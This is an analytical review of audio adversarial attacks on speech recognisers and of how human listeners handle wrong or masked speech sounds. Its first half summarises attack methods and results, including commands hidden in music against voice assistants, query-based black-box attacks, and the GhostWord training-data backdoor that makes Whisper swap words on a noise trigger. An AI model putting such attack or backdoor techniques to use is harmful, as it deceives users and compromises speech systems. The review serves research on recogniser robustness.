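The selection rule may explain why random frames did so well. A frame was selected if silencing it changed even one word. If 40% of frames met that rule, about 40% of the random ones would too. The frames were also long, at 128 milliseconds, and a new one began every 32 milliseconds. Neighbouring frames therefore shared three-quarters of their audio, so a random frame often contained much of the same speech as a selected one.

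It is also unclear whether the changes were inaudible. Kaldi's WER stayed below 9% when Eisenhofer and colleagues removed everything below the masking threshold. DeepSpeech's WER was 44% after a similar deletion, which suggests that DeepSpeech was much more fragile, the recordings were harder, or the deletion also removed audible sound. The fall in PESQ to 3.13 would fit the last explanation.

### Why silencing can point to the wrong sounds

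Silencing a sound, or occlusion, has the same effect as adding a copy of it with the sign reversed. The perturbation is exactly as strong as the speech (a local SNR of 0 dB), so a 70 dB vowel receives a 70 dB perturbation and a 55 dB fricative receives a 55 dB one. Occlusion therefore perturbs loud sounds more strongly than quiet ones, and it perturbs all but the faintest sounds far more strongly than a typical attack would.

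Silencing also changes the sound in only one way, by removing it. A small perturbation can instead push the sound towards a different one. Suppose a recogniser's score for "back" is 6 points higher than its score for any other word, and that we can measure the following effects:

| Part of "back" | Lead after silencing it | Lead lost per unit of the best small perturbation | Units needed to remove the lead |
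|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel | −4 | 1 | 6 |
| Final "k" | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the word "back", occlusion would select the vowel, because silencing it changes the word, and pass over the "k", because the rest of the word is enough to identify it. But a perturbation that makes the "k" sound more like a "t" could turn "back" into "bat" with a third of the strength needed on the vowel.

The same problem could have affected Wu and Rajan's experiment. They selected frames by removing all the sound but attacked them by changing only the part below the masking threshold. A frame essential for recognition may be quite robust to that smaller change, which would reduce the advantage of selected frames over random ones. A better test would make the intended kind of change to one frame at a time and measure how large it must be to cause an error.

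### Does it help to alter less of the recording?

Liu, Wan and Ding (2019), in *Towards Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, chose individual samples at random instead of whole frames. Their white-box attack makes DeepSpeech transcribe audio as a chosen phrase. It perturbs only those samples until the transcript is one character away from the target, then gives extra weight to the stretch of audio that produced the wrong character. If the target is "world" and the transcript is "warld", the search concentrates on the audio transcribed as "a".

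The table shows their results with the best of four ways of measuring the perturbation's size.

| Samples altered | Success | Level of the perturbation's peak below the speech's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 27.4 dB |
| 15% | 100% | 36.0 dB |
| 30% | 100% | 42.5 dB |

An attack can evidently succeed while leaving 70% or more of the samples unchanged, but altering fewer samples required much larger changes to each one. If the typical change was proportional to the peak, the attack on 5% of samples used about five times as much total energy as the attack on 30%, so random thinning made the perturbation less efficient.

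Although the method left most samples unaltered, it still perturbed every part of the recording, because a 25-millisecond frame contains 400 samples and a random 5% is about 20 per frame. Until the weighting begins near the end of the search, the method changes how densely the perturbation covers the recording, not which part it covers.

With 30% of samples altered, Liu and colleagues' attack took under five minutes, compared with about an hour for Carlini and Wagner's, and its noise was at least 4.8 dB quieter. Liu and colleagues credit sampling and weighting for the improvement. However, the figures for Carlini and Wagner's attack involve different target phrases, and no version of the new attack altered every sample. The researchers also did not compare chosen samples with random ones, so the effect of position remains unknown.

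*FAAG* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead tested a continuous stretch of audio. Its attack, also white-box and aimed at DeepSpeech, hides a short phrase in the opening of a longer recording. It uses the speaker's pace to estimate how much audio the phrase needs. If a three-second recording has a 45-character transcript, each character takes about 67 milliseconds, so a 15-character phrase would need roughly the first second.

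The researchers compared altering only the opening with altering the entire recording, using 100 TIMIT recordings and various voice commands. DeepSpeech transcribed 90.5% of the command's characters correctly when they altered the opening and 88.9% when they altered everything. Creating all 100 altered recordings took 21 minutes with the first method and 51 with the second. They report that the perturbation was somewhat louder when confined to the opening, at 33.1 dB against 28.4 dB, but their printed formula would give values close to zero for any quiet perturbation, so the difference is hard to interpret.

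The same study also tested attacks on the middle and end of one recording, using one phrase. Attacking the opening worked as well as or better than attacking the whole recording. At the end, the success rate was always below 25%, and DeepSpeech usually missed the phrase's first word. In the middle, the attack never worked. This is a rare comparison of all three positions on a CTC recogniser, and it seems to show that the start is the most vulnerable.

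However, the method favours the start of the recording. The search makes the short clip produce the phrase on its own and then joins the clip to the rest of the recording. At the start, DeepSpeech processes the clip with nothing before it, just as it did during the search. In the middle or at the end, its recurrent layers also carry information from earlier speech, which was absent during the search. Miao and colleagues suggest that the language model's use of earlier text causes the failures. Under either explanation, a search that included the earlier speech might succeed, so the result doesn't show that the middle of the recording is robust.

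In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with neighbouring words. They tried to add "open the door and" to the original transcript by altering the silence at one end of a recording, and succeeded 85% of the time. When the silence comes before the speech, they recommend altering only the first 70% of it, because a perturbation close to the first real word can damage that word too.

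### Guiding the search with speech or music

An attacker who sees only the transcript can't calculate a gradient, and random noise may reveal little about what to try next. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) found an extreme example in *PhantomSound*. When they mixed recordings of "stop" and "backward", Google's speech service returned no text, so an attacker whose search reached this mixture could not tell whether they were getting closer to their goal.

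They instead added short fragments of speech. The attack picks a random fragment, adds it to the recording, and keeps it if the transcript moves closer to the target or, in an untargeted attack, becomes wrong. A second stage then makes the perturbation quieter. The paper calls the fragments phonemes, but they are random cuts of 50 to 300 milliseconds from recordings of single words. Many must contain parts of two sounds, so the results can't show which phonemes are most disruptive.

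The researchers compared how many queries an untargeted attack needed at the same level of distortion, using the same ten commands on two versions of Deep Speech.

| Method | What the attacker sees | Queries, Deep Speech 1 | Queries, Deep Speech 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech fragments | Transcript only | 185 | 226 |
| Random noise | Transcript only | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |
| Score-based search | Model's scores | 206 | 197 |
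| Gradient search | Entire model | 90 | 75 |

Starting with speech fragments clearly worked better than starting with noise. The experiment did not compare good positions with random ones, so this is evidence about what kind of sound to add rather than where to add it. The full method also reuses each gradient estimate several times, which may account for some of its efficiency.

Placement can also mean choosing the audio that will carry the perturbation. In *Hearing Without Noticing?* (2026), Xu, Wei and colleagues hide a voice command in music. Their method calculates the masking thresholds of different music segments and selects the one that best covers the command's frequencies. Dense electronic music, for example, can conceal more than soft piano music. The method then shapes the perturbation to avoid sharp, irregular peaks that would attract a listener's attention.

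In tests through loudspeakers on Gemini, Alexa and the Chinese assistant Doubao, the attack always succeeded. So did an earlier method, KENKU, while another, Occam, succeeded 78% of the time. The new attack's advantage was clearer in audibility, as about 10% of participants detected speech in its audio, compared with over 43% for a baseline. As in Wu and Rajan's experiment, sound quality benefited more than attack effectiveness, although KENKU's 100% success rate left no room for improvement.

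The comparison covers the whole method, so it can't show how much the choice of segment contributed. The selection rule picks music in which listeners are unlikely to notice the command. It doesn't take the recogniser into account, so it doesn't identify where in the music a recogniser is most easily misled.

### How exact must the timing be?

A quiet perturbation can depend on the precise alignment of two waveforms. Suppose that, at one frequency in one frame, the speech has strength S and the perturbation has strength D. Their combined energy is

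S² + D² + 2SD cos θ

where θ is the difference in phase, meaning how far one wave is ahead of the other within its cycle. With S = 10 and D = 1, the speech alone has an energy of 100. The perturbation raises this to 121 if the waves line up and lowers it to 81 if they are opposed, which are changes of about 0.8 and −0.9 dB. If θ is random, the average energy is 101, a change of only 0.04 dB.

At 1,000 Hz, half a cycle lasts half a millisecond, so a shift of that size turns the first case into the second. An attack that tailors a quiet perturbation to a recording can use this alignment and may fail without it. If the perturbation is much stronger than the speech at that frequency, as it can be during a pause or a stop closure, the term D² dominates. With S = 1 and D = 10, the energy rises by 19 to 21 dB whatever the phase, so the perturbation only has to fall in roughly the right frame.

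Miao and colleagues' results suggest that keeping the perturbation aligned with the speech may not be enough for an attack to work. They placed a clean recording in front of attacked recordings, which moved the speech and the perturbation together. DeepSpeech no longer output the target phrase, whether the attack had altered the opening or the whole recording. Its transcripts were about 92% accurate, compared with 96% for two clean recordings joined in the same way. The added speech changed the context before the perturbation, and it may also have changed where the frame boundaries fell within the perturbation. This test, too, used only one phrase and one clean recording, so it is too small to establish how general the effect is.

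Timing is harder to control when an attacker plays a perturbation while someone is speaking. Guo and colleagues therefore designed their perturbation to work on average over several delays, spaced 100 milliseconds apart. They expected it to tolerate errors of up to 400 milliseconds, but success fell steadily as the error grew. That limit was ambitious, since a 400-millisecond delay would entirely miss a one-word command, which they put at 281 to 387 milliseconds long.

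Another of their tests suggests untargeted attacks need less precision than targeted ones. They made four perturbations for one man's recordings of "stop", "right", "yes" and "down", then added them to the same words spoken by 100 other people. The recognisers made some error on 98% of the men's recordings and 74% of the women's. The output was the chosen wrong word more than half the time for men and less than 40% of the time for women. Other people's voices don't match the original waveform to within a fraction of a millisecond, so many of these errors can't have depended on exact alignment. A control with random speech fragments at the same level would show whether the shape of the perturbations mattered.

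### Triggers planted during training

All of these attacks use weaknesses in an unaltered recogniser, whereas a backdoor attack creates a new weakness by altering some of its training data. In *GhostWord*, Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that changes a single word. They laid a fixed noise pattern about 400 milliseconds long over a random word in a training recording and replaced that word in the transcript with a chosen one. They did this with four patterns, each paired with its own word, in 10% of the training recordings.

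After this training, adding a noise pattern to any word should make the recogniser write the word paired with that pattern instead. This worked 90.8% of the time on Whisper small in English and 93.2% on Whisper medium, with noise at least 22 dB quieter than the speech. Other words were mostly unaffected, and their WER on Whisper small rose from 16.4% to 18.1%.

The attack still worked with moderate timing errors, but larger ones reduced its success. The recogniser may have learned some of this tolerance during training. The researchers centred the pattern in words longer than 400 milliseconds, so it began at different points in different words, and the software they used to locate each word can misplace its boundaries.

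This tolerance can't be used as an estimate for ordinary perturbations. The patterns are simple random noise, which at such levels has little effect on a recogniser without the backdoor. Their success depends on how well the recogniser learned to associate a pattern with a word, and they can work on words that would otherwise be hard to disrupt.

Other changes to the audio can still weaken an attack that tolerates timing errors. When Nafez and colleagues compressed the audio heavily as MP3, the attack's success rate on Whisper small fell from 90.8% to 61.1%, while the word error rate on speech without a trigger stayed at about 15%.

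## Where in a word do human listeners notice a wrong sound?

Listeners have most trouble recognising a word when the wrong sound comes at its beginning, though a small change there often has little effect. They can understand a word whether or not they notice the wrong sound.

### How words compete as the sound arrives

Listeners begin to identify a word before it ends. After "cap", they could be hearing "captain", "captive", "capital" or "cap" itself. If the next sound is "t", "capital" no longer fits, and the sounds after the "t" separate "captain" from "captive". A word's uniqueness point is the first sound at which no other word the listener knows still fits.

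*Functional parallelism in spoken word-recognition* (Marslen-Wilson, 1987) gives the example of "trespass", which becomes unique at the "p" because until then it could still be "tress" or "trestle". If the sentence has already ruled out those two words, the listener may identify "trespass" at the first "s". "Recognition point" is Marslen-Wilson's term for the moment when sound and context together leave one candidate.

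He describes an experiment that tested whether several words are active at once. People heard "captain" or "captive" while a string of letters appeared on a screen, and they had to decide whether the letters formed a real word. The letters might spell "ship", which people associate with "captain", or "guard", which they associate with "captive". When the letters appeared just before the two spoken words diverged, people responded faster to both "ship" and "guard". When the letters appeared at the end of the spoken word, people responded faster only to the one related to what they had heard. Several of the experiments below also use this method, called cross-modal priming.

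In another experiment, listeners pressed a button when they heard a particular speech sound in one of 60 three-syllable words. The further the sound came after the recognition point, the faster they responded, and the correlation between distance and response time was 0.89. They seem to have identified the word first and then used their knowledge of its pronunciation.

Words can also compete when they start at different moments. In *Competition in spoken word recognition*, listeners tried to spot real words inside nonsense strings, some of which were the beginnings of longer words. For example, "mess" occurs inside the beginning of "domestic". The longer words affected how well listeners spotted the short ones.

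The uniqueness point is less useful for short words. Most common English words have one syllable, and Paul Luce calculated in 1986 that most one-syllable words become unique only at their end or later. Marslen-Wilson replies that the way a vowel is pronounced often signals the next consonant early, and that context narrows the possible words. Magnuson and Crinnion (2022) list the idea that listeners receive "something like phonemes" among the field's simplifying assumptions that researchers know to be wrong. Neighbouring sounds overlap, so a uniqueness point is better understood as a short stretch of speech than as an instant.

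### Why the first sound might matter most

Marslen-Wilson and Welsh proposed the original cohort model in 1978. In this model, the first two or three phonemes a listener hears activate every word that begins with them (Luce and Cluff, 1998). These words form the cohort, and they drop out as soon as they fail to match the sound or the context, until one remains.

The model predicts that a word is vulnerable to errors from its beginning to its recognition point. A wrong first sound keeps the intended word out of the cohort, and a wrong sound later on removes the word if the listener has not yet recognised it. An error after the recognition point comes too late to prevent recognition.

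Marslen-Wilson and Welsh asked people to repeat a recorded passage aloud as they heard it. Some words contained a wrong sound, and people often said the correct word without hesitating. They did this more often when the change was small, when the word was predictable, and when the error was in the third syllable rather than the first. The effect of position fits a model in which a word has to match from the start, but people also corrected some errors in the first syllable, which that model does not predict.

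Marslen-Wilson and Zwitserlood (1989), in *Accessing spoken words*, used a priming experiment in Dutch to argue that word beginnings are important. People recognised the written word "bij" (bee) faster after hearing "honing" (honey). Hearing "woning" (dwelling) or the invented word "foning" gave no reliable advantage, although both differ from "honing" only in the first sound.

### Evidence that a wrong first sound can still lead to the right word

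Connine, Blasko and Titone challenged this view in their 1993 paper *Do the Beginnings of Spoken Words Have a Special Status in Auditory Word Recognition?* They also used priming, with invented words that each differed from a real English word by one sound. They measured each change by how many phonetic features it altered, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate or where the tongue blocks the air. "B" and "p" differ in one feature, and "b" and "s" differ in several. Invented words that differed by only one or two features still primed words related in meaning to the real word, but larger changes removed the effect. Changes in the middle of a word had similar effects to changes at the start. They concluded that the overall match matters and that the beginning has no special status.

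Competition alone does not explain why the Dutch experiment had a different result. "Woning" is a real word and could have suppressed "honing", but "foning" is not a word. The Dutch rhymes may have had an effect too small or too late for the test to detect.

Eye movements can reveal how words compete because they follow recognition continuously. *Infant word recognition* (Mayor and Plunkett, 2014) describes a 1998 experiment by Allopenna, Magnuson and Tanenhaus in which adults heard an instruction to move one of four objects on a screen. When the word was "beaker", the other objects could be a beetle (which shares its opening sounds), a speaker (which rhymes with it) and an unrelated carriage. Soon after the word began, people looked at both the beaker and the beetle. Later, they also looked at the speaker more than at the carriage, though this effect was smaller than for the beetle. Listeners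 therefore considered "speaker" even though it begins differently from "beaker". All the words were pronounced correctly, so the experiment shows how words compete but does not directly test what happens when a sound is wrong.

Allopenna and colleagues reproduced these results with TRACE, a computer model that McClelland and Elman introduced in 1986. TRACE has units for phonetic features, phonemes and words, and each unit's activation rises as matching sounds arrive. Active phonemes raise the activation of words that contain them, active words raise the activation of their phonemes, and units on the same level suppress each other.

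In the TRACE model of speech perception, if someone says "gaptain" for "captain", the "g" activates words such as "gap" and "gather", which start to suppress other words. "Captain" also gains a little activation at first, because "g" and "k" share most of their features. The remaining sounds match "captain" better, so it overtakes the others but rises later than usual. If the error is in the last sound, as in "captaim", "captain" is already well ahead when the "m" arrives. The beginning of a word therefore matters more in TRACE, even though the model has no rule that a word must match from the start.

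Marslen-Wilson doubted that the TRACE model could explain his priming results. In that model, "captain" and "captive" suppress each other from the start, so neither should be very active before they diverge, yet both had primed related words by then. He did accept that candidate words should vary in how active they are, because frequent words gain an early advantage. In one test, listeners took 387 milliseconds to confirm that a frequent word such as "street" was real and 474 milliseconds for a rare one such as "streak", measured from the final consonant that separates them.

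### Is it the position or the type of sound?

Because most English words begin with a consonant, the effects of a sound's position and its type are easy to confuse. Mayor and Plunkett separated the two in TRACE simulations, using the words that typical English-learning children understand at 15, 18 and 24 months. These vocabularies contained 49, 131 and 217 words, plus a few test words for the youngest group.

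They presented "ball" to the model correctly, with a wrong consonant ("gall") and with a wrong vowel ("bule"). To compare the results with children's eye movements, they converted the activation of the target word, a_t, and that of a second pictured word, a_d, into a share of looking time:

share of looking at the target = e^(2a_t) / (e^(2a_t) + e^(2a_d))

If the target has an activation of 0.7 and the other word has none, the target's share is 80%. If a wrong sound lowers the target's activation to 0.4, its share falls to 69%. In the simulations, the target's share reached about 80% for correct pronunciations and roughly 60% to 75% for wrong ones, so the model still identified the target.

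The effect of a wrong first consonant grew with vocabulary size, while the effect of a wrong vowel hardly changed. Mayor and Plunkett attribute this to the number of competing words that start with the same consonant, which rose from an average of about four at 15 months to nine at 24 months.

They then swapped the first two sounds of every word, so that "bus" became "ubs". With these words, a larger vocabulary increased the damage from a wrong vowel in first position but not from a wrong consonant in second position. Position therefore mattered more than the type of sound in TRACE.

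TRACE describes vowels and consonants with the same seven features and isn't built to favour either. The simulations show that position alone can create what looks like a special role for consonants, but they don't rule out a real preference for consonants in people. They were also limited to comparing the first two sounds of a word, in vocabularies far smaller than an adult's. In a 20,000-word dictionary of American English that Marslen-Wilson analysed, more than 40 words on average still fit after the first two sounds.

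In the TRACE model, the damage from a wrong first sound depended partly on which words that sound brought into competition. At 18 months, "b" words had 31 competitors with the same first sound and "p" words had five. TRACE still recognised "bed" when the "b" changed to "p", but it failed to recognise "pig" when the "p" changed to "b".

### Noticing, recognising and slowing down

Researchers measure the effect of a wrong sound in at least three ways, which may give different results. They can test whether listeners notice the sound, whether they still recognise the word, and how much longer they take to respond.

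For *Listening for Mispronunciations* (1973), Cole had people listen to a story and press a button whenever they heard a mispronounced word. They noticed large changes more often than small ones. In this and later studies, Cole and his colleagues found that listeners caught more errors at the beginning of words than at the end. This fits the repetition experiment, in which people often corrected late errors without hesitating. Once listeners have recognised a word, they may pay less attention to the rest of it.

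Another of Marslen-Wilson's experiments measured how quickly people notice a wrong sound, rather than how often. Listeners decided whether a sequence of sounds was a real word. They rejected invented words such as "trenker" about 450 milliseconds after the sounds stopped matching the beginning of any English word. This delay was the same whether the mismatch came early or late, and whether one real word or more than 70 had fitted until then.

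If listeners detect errors in the same way, they may not be able to notice a wrong sound until some time after they hear it. Someone who hears "bictionary" out of context can't tell at first that the "b" is wrong, because many words begin with "b". Even "bick" could become "bicker", and only the "sh" sound that follows rules out every English word. In "dictiomary", by contrast, listeners can tell that the "m" is wrong as soon as they hear it. They should therefore react sooner after a wrong sound when it comes late in a word, even if they miss more of these late errors.

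"Bictionary" also shows how people can notice an error and still understand the word. Listeners can recognise the word as long as "dictionary" fits the sounds better than any other word, and no other word comes close. They notice the error by comparing the sounds with the normal pronunciation. They can do this after recognising the word, and may need to recognise it before they can say which sound was wrong.

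Listeners may miss a wrong sound when it creates another real word. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* predicts that a listener who hears "cap" on its own will not detect an error, even if the speaker meant "cat". It predicts that the listener will detect the error in "cactut", because the word activates "cactus" and then conflicts with it. These are predictions from a model, but they suggest that the most harmful errors can also be the hardest to notice.

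In studies of infants, slow recognition of a mispronounced word can look like a failure to recognise it. In an experiment that Mayor and Plunkett reanalysed, infants saw two pictures and heard one of them named. They looked most at the correct picture about 1.0 second after a correct pronunciation and about 2.1 seconds after a wrong one. By then the trial was ending, and the original analysis had found no sign that infants recognised the mispronounced names. An earlier study with longer trials did find recognition, with children looking at the correct picture 73% of the time after correct names and 61% after mispronounced ones.

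### How large is the change?

Large changes usually disrupt word recognition more, but how well listeners know the word also matters. White et al. (2013) taught adults invented words, presenting some more often than others. They then tracked eye movements as the adults heard the words with a wrong first consonant, which differed from the correct one by one feature in one experiment and by two in another. Listeners were more likely to take a word with a large change as the name of something new if they had learned the original well. They tended to accept a small change if they had heard the original only a few times.

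Massar and Conwell (2025), in *Graded Sensitivity to Vowel Mispronunciations in Newly Learned Words*, asked whether the same is true of vowels. They taught 73 English-speaking adults 30 invented consonant-vowel-consonant words as names for unfamiliar objects. Participants heard ten of the words three times each, ten five times and ten seven times. In the test, they heard a word and clicked on either a picture of the learned object or a picture of a new one.

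Some of the words had the wrong vowel. A small change kept the tongue in the same part of the mouth, front or back ("bit" to "bet"), while a large change moved it between front and back ("bit" to "boot"). Small changes altered 1.3 features on average, and large ones altered 3.2.

People chose the learned object less often after a small change, and less often still after a large one. The table shows the study's statistical estimates converted to odds ratios. The odds are the probability of choosing the learned object divided by the probability of choosing the new one. A ratio of 4 means the odds were four times as high for the first pronunciation as for the second.

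| Times heard in training | Correct compared with small change | Correct compared with large change | Small change compared with large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 14 | 28 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 27 | 53 | 2.0 |

The last column is almost constant, so familiarity seems to have made people less willing to accept any wrong vowel, without making the size of the change more important. Massar and Conwell instead emphasise that large changes had a particularly strong effect on familiar words. People chose the new object significantly more than half the time only when they had heard the word seven times and the change was large.

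The clicks measured how people interpreted the word, so someone could hear the wrong vowel clearly, attribute it to an accent and still choose the learned object. The wrong sound was always in the middle of the word, so the study can't show whether vowels are more or less vulnerable at other positions.

A count of features also leaves out competing words. Mayor and Plunkett found that changing "bottle" to "kottle" in TRACE reduced the activation of "bottle" more than changing it to "sottle" did, although "sottle" is the larger change. Children know many words that begin like "kottle", such as "cot", "cat" and "cup", and these suppressed "bottle". The model responded consistently to the size of a change only after Mayor and Plunkett weakened the suppression between words or between phonemes.

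### Vowels, consonants and stress

Adults seem to rely more on consonants than on vowels to identify words. Massar and Conwell cite a 2019 review by Nazzi and Cutler that found this pattern across 13 languages and several kinds of experiment. In one study that Massar and Conwell describe, adults confused newly learned words more often when the words shared consonants than when they shared vowels. In another, listeners briefly exposed to an unfamiliar accent adapted to changed vowels in familiar words, but not to changed consonants. Accents often change vowels, so tolerating a wrong vowel may be useful. Massar and Conwell did not test wrong consonants themselves, so their results neither support nor contradict this difference.

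The preference for consonants may begin in infancy. Von Holzen, Nishibayashi and Nazzi (2018), in *Consonant and Vowel Processing in Word Form Segmentation*, recorded brain responses in 32 French-learning infants aged eight months. The infants responded to wrong consonants at the start of newly heard words, but most showed no sensitivity to wrong vowels in the middle. The results for wrong consonants at the end were inconclusive. Here too, a preference for consonants and an advantage for the start of a word could each explain much of the pattern.

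The effect of wrong stress depends on the language. In English, moving the stress usually changes a vowel too, as in "OBject" and "obJECT". The psycholinguist Anne Cutler tested rare pairs that differ only in stress, such as "FORbear" and "forBEAR", and found that the two words in each pair prime other words as if they sounded identical. English listeners seem to make little use of stress alone to recognize words.

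Dutch listeners make more use of stress. Van Donselaar, Koster and Cutler, in *Exploring the role of lexical stress in lexical recognition*, played the first two syllables of words and then showed a complete word on a screen. Hearing "okTO" helped people recognise "oktober", while hearing "OCto", the start of "octopus", made "oktober" harder to recognise. In *Stress and lexical activation in Dutch*, people were slower to judge whether a word such as "atleet" (athlete) was related to "sport" when it was wrongly stressed. But they seldom mistook a wrongly stressed "atlas" for "atleet", so the stress pattern did not override the other sounds.

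### What does the sentence add?

Context lets listeners recognise words from less sound. In a 1980 experiment by Grosjean, which Marslen-Wilson describes, people heard longer and longer fragments of a word until they could identify it. They needed 199 milliseconds on average when the word was in a sentence and 333 milliseconds when they heard the same recording alone. A wrong sound 250 milliseconds into the word could therefore come after listeners recognise the word in a sentence, but before they recognise it alone.

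According to Marslen-Wilson, context does not initially stop listeners from activating words that don't fit the sentence. In priming experiments with sentences, both "captain" and "captive" were active early on, and the word that fit better gained an advantage only after about 200 milliseconds. The first sounds of a word would therefore matter even in a predictable sentence.

Expectation can also help people find errors. In *Theta oscillations mediate pre-activation of highly expected word initial phonemes*, participants judged whether target words were mispronounced and were right about 95% of the time. They took 142 milliseconds longer when a cue had not told them what to expect. Yet people repeating a passage aloud corrected more errors in predictable words. The tasks probably explain the difference, since people following a message have little reason to compare each sound with the expected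 one, as they can when looking for errors.

### Is a sound hidden by noise the same as a wrong sound?

Listeners can fail to notice that a speech sound is missing when another noise replaces it, an effect called phonemic restoration. In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970), Warren replaced the first "s" of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence with a cough. Of 20 listeners, 19 reported that no speech sound was missing, and the other named the wrong sound. None could locate the cough accurately. When Warren left a silent gap instead, listeners found it easily.

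Warren's question could not separate what people heard from what they guessed. In *Phonemic Restoration* (1981), Samuel compared words in which noise replaced a sound with words in which noise was added to the sound. If listeners fully restore a missing sound, the two versions should sound the same. Listeners found them harder to tell apart in real words than in invented ones, which suggests that knowing a word affects what people hear. The versions were also harder to tell apart when the noise resembled the speech sound, as a hiss resembles "s". A predictable sentence mainly made people more willing to say that the word was intact.

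In TRACE, an active word raises the activation of its own phonemes, which could explain how listeners fill in a missing one. Psychologists have disputed for decades whether such feedback occurs in people or the word influences only their later judgement.

Noise and a wrong sound give a listener different information. Suppose the sentence so far makes "bear" ten times as likely as "pear", and that a clear "b" or "p" favours the matching word by 20 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives these results:

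| First sound | Odds from the sound itself | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| Clear "b" | 20 to 1 for "bear" | 200 to 1 for "bear" |
| Hidden by noise | Even | 10 to 1 for "bear" |
| Clear "p" | 20 to 1 for "pear" | 2 to 1 for "pear" |

When noise hides the first sound, listeners rely on context to identify the word. A clear "p" is evidence for the wrong word, and here it is strong enough to outweigh the context. Silence can also mislead listeners because it resembles the closure of a stop consonant, whereas a cough gives them a reason for the missing sound.

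The evidence that word beginnings matter more to listeners comes largely from experiments with wrong sounds, which lead listeners to consider the wrong words. When noise hides the first sound, every word that fits the rest is still possible, so the start of a word may be less critical when its sound is hidden than when it is wrong. To compare the two directly, researchers would need to place wrong sounds and noise at the same points in the same words. They can run the same test on speech recognisers.

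## Do recognisers respond to wrong or missing sounds as listeners do?

Recognisers respond to wrong or missing sounds only partly as listeners do. Whisper usually writes the intended word when a speaker mispronounces one, and wav2vec 2.0 uses the next sound to interpret a changed consonant, much as listeners do. But noise in place of a missing sound misleads both recognisers more than silence does, whereas it helps people hear the word as complete. The evidence that the position of a wrong sound matters is weak. In a study of natural speech errors, Whisper did worst when the wrong sound came at the start of a word, but the differences between positions were not statistically significant.

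### Slips of the tongue

Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025), in *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, tested WhisperX on 5,300 slips of the tongue from unscripted podcasts. WhisperX uses Whisper (here the large-v2 model) to transcribe long recordings. Their database records both what each speaker said and what they meant to say. Some slips change a sound, such as "abit" for "about". Others replace a whole word, such as "username" for "password".

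The researchers sorted the transcripts into three groups. A corrected transcript has the intended word, a faithful one has what the speaker said, and an incorrect one has neither.

| Type of slip | Corrected | Faithful | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sound | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| Wrong word | 43% | 31% | 26% |

Whisper therefore recovered the intended word from most mispronunciations, as people often do when they repeat a flawed recording aloud. The 2% may be slightly too low, because a transcript counted as faithful only if its spelling matched the recorded error exactly, and a mispronunciation that isn't a word has no standard spelling.

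When comparing positions of the wrong sound within a word, Alderete and colleagues counted both corrected and faithful transcripts as accurate. Accuracy was highest when the wrong sound was in the middle of the word, lower at the end and lowest at the start. Because so few transcripts were faithful, this order mainly reflects how often Whisper recovered the intended word. The low accuracy at the start would fit the evidence that listeners have most trouble with a wrong first sound.

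However, a chi-square test found no significant effect of position, and the written results give the order of the positions but not the number of errors at each. The paper nevertheless concludes that position influences the transcription of sound errors. The test could have missed a real effect, because the program that sorted the transcripts was right only 85% of the time in the last check. If its mistakes were random, they would have made the positions look more alike.

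Even a significant result would not have separated the effect of position from that of the type of sound. Alderete and colleagues suggest that errors in the middle of a word may be easier to correct because vowels are long and have clear formants. They also compared parts of the syllable. Accuracy was highest for errors in the nucleus, which is usually a vowel, and lowest for errors in the consonants before it, but these differences weren't significant either.

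When speakers broke off a wrong word partway through, the share of corrected transcripts was 43 percentage points higher than when they finished it. The researchers argue that a fragment gives less evidence for the wrong word, so the model can rely more on context. But in one example, "there's a mov–, book talking about", the speaker went on to say the right word. A transcript that left out the fragment would contain "book" and could count as corrected even if the model had inferred nothing.

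### Are the same words difficult for people?

Alderete and colleagues did not test any listeners. Wepner, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *What the Filler?*, gave 54 people and nine recognisers the same 46 utterances of conversational Austrian German, each containing a pause, restart or similar interruption. The recognisers were versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, and four had received extra training on similar conversations.

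The recognisers had an average word error rate of 19.3%, compared with 9.2% for people, but mostly the same things made a word difficult for both. Errors were more likely on short words and on words next to other errors. Less common words caused more errors when they were pronounced unusually.

The researchers reached this conclusion with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the words into groups with different error rates. The tree could split words by whether a person or a recogniser had transcribed them, but it did so in only one group. That group contained less common words with a near-standard pronunciation, in utterances where the speaker had completed a grammatical unit before pausing. Recognisers got 4.7% of these words wrong and people 2.6%.

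This is good evidence that people and recognisers struggle with similar words in conversation. It provides little evidence about individual sounds, because the measure of unusual pronunciation counted the changed sounds but did not record their positions in the word.

Recognisers and listeners can still make different errors. In a comparison described in a University of Zurich press release, English listeners almost always wrote grammatical sentences, though sometimes only fragments, while wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the most difficult conditions.

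### Does noise help recognisers fill a gap?

In *Under the Hood*, Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025) looked for a counterpart to phonemic restoration in the encoders of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v3. Phonemic restoration makes people overlook a missing sound when the gap is filled with noise, but not when it is left silent.

They used 30 English words and 30 invented ones, in pairs such as "taxonomy" and "nastonomy" that share their last two syllables. The target sound was always "m", "n", "r" or "l" at the start of the final syllable. The researchers compared a clean recording with four altered versions:

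- noise added to the target sound at the same level
- noise replacing the target sound and its immediate surroundings
- silence replacing that same stretch
- silence replacing only the target sound

The last version leaves traces of the missing sound in its neighbours, because adjacent sounds overlap.

Gessinger and colleagues examined the encoder's vectors rather than the transcripts. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify three properties of a sound from these vectors: where in the mouth the speaker makes it (place), how the air flows (manner) and whether the vocal cords vibrate (voicing). If a probe correctly identifies a property of a missing sound, the encoder has recovered some information about that sound from the surrounding audio.

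Adding noise to the sound did the least harm in both recognisers, and replacing the sound with noise did the most. The table compares noise with silence over the same stretch, using odds ratios converted from the study's estimates. A value of 4 means the odds of a correct answer were four times as high with silence as with noise.

| Property | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 2.4 | 4.4 |
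| Manner | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Voicing | 4.2 | 9.0 |

The probes' mistakes suggest that this is because the encoders processed the noise as a hiss in the speech, while a listener attributes it to something else, such as a cough. In the layers where the probes worked best, 74% of the confusions for wav2vec 2.0 and 56% for Whisper were with fricatives when noise replaced the sound. When silence replaced it, stops were the most common confusion, at 31% and 41%.

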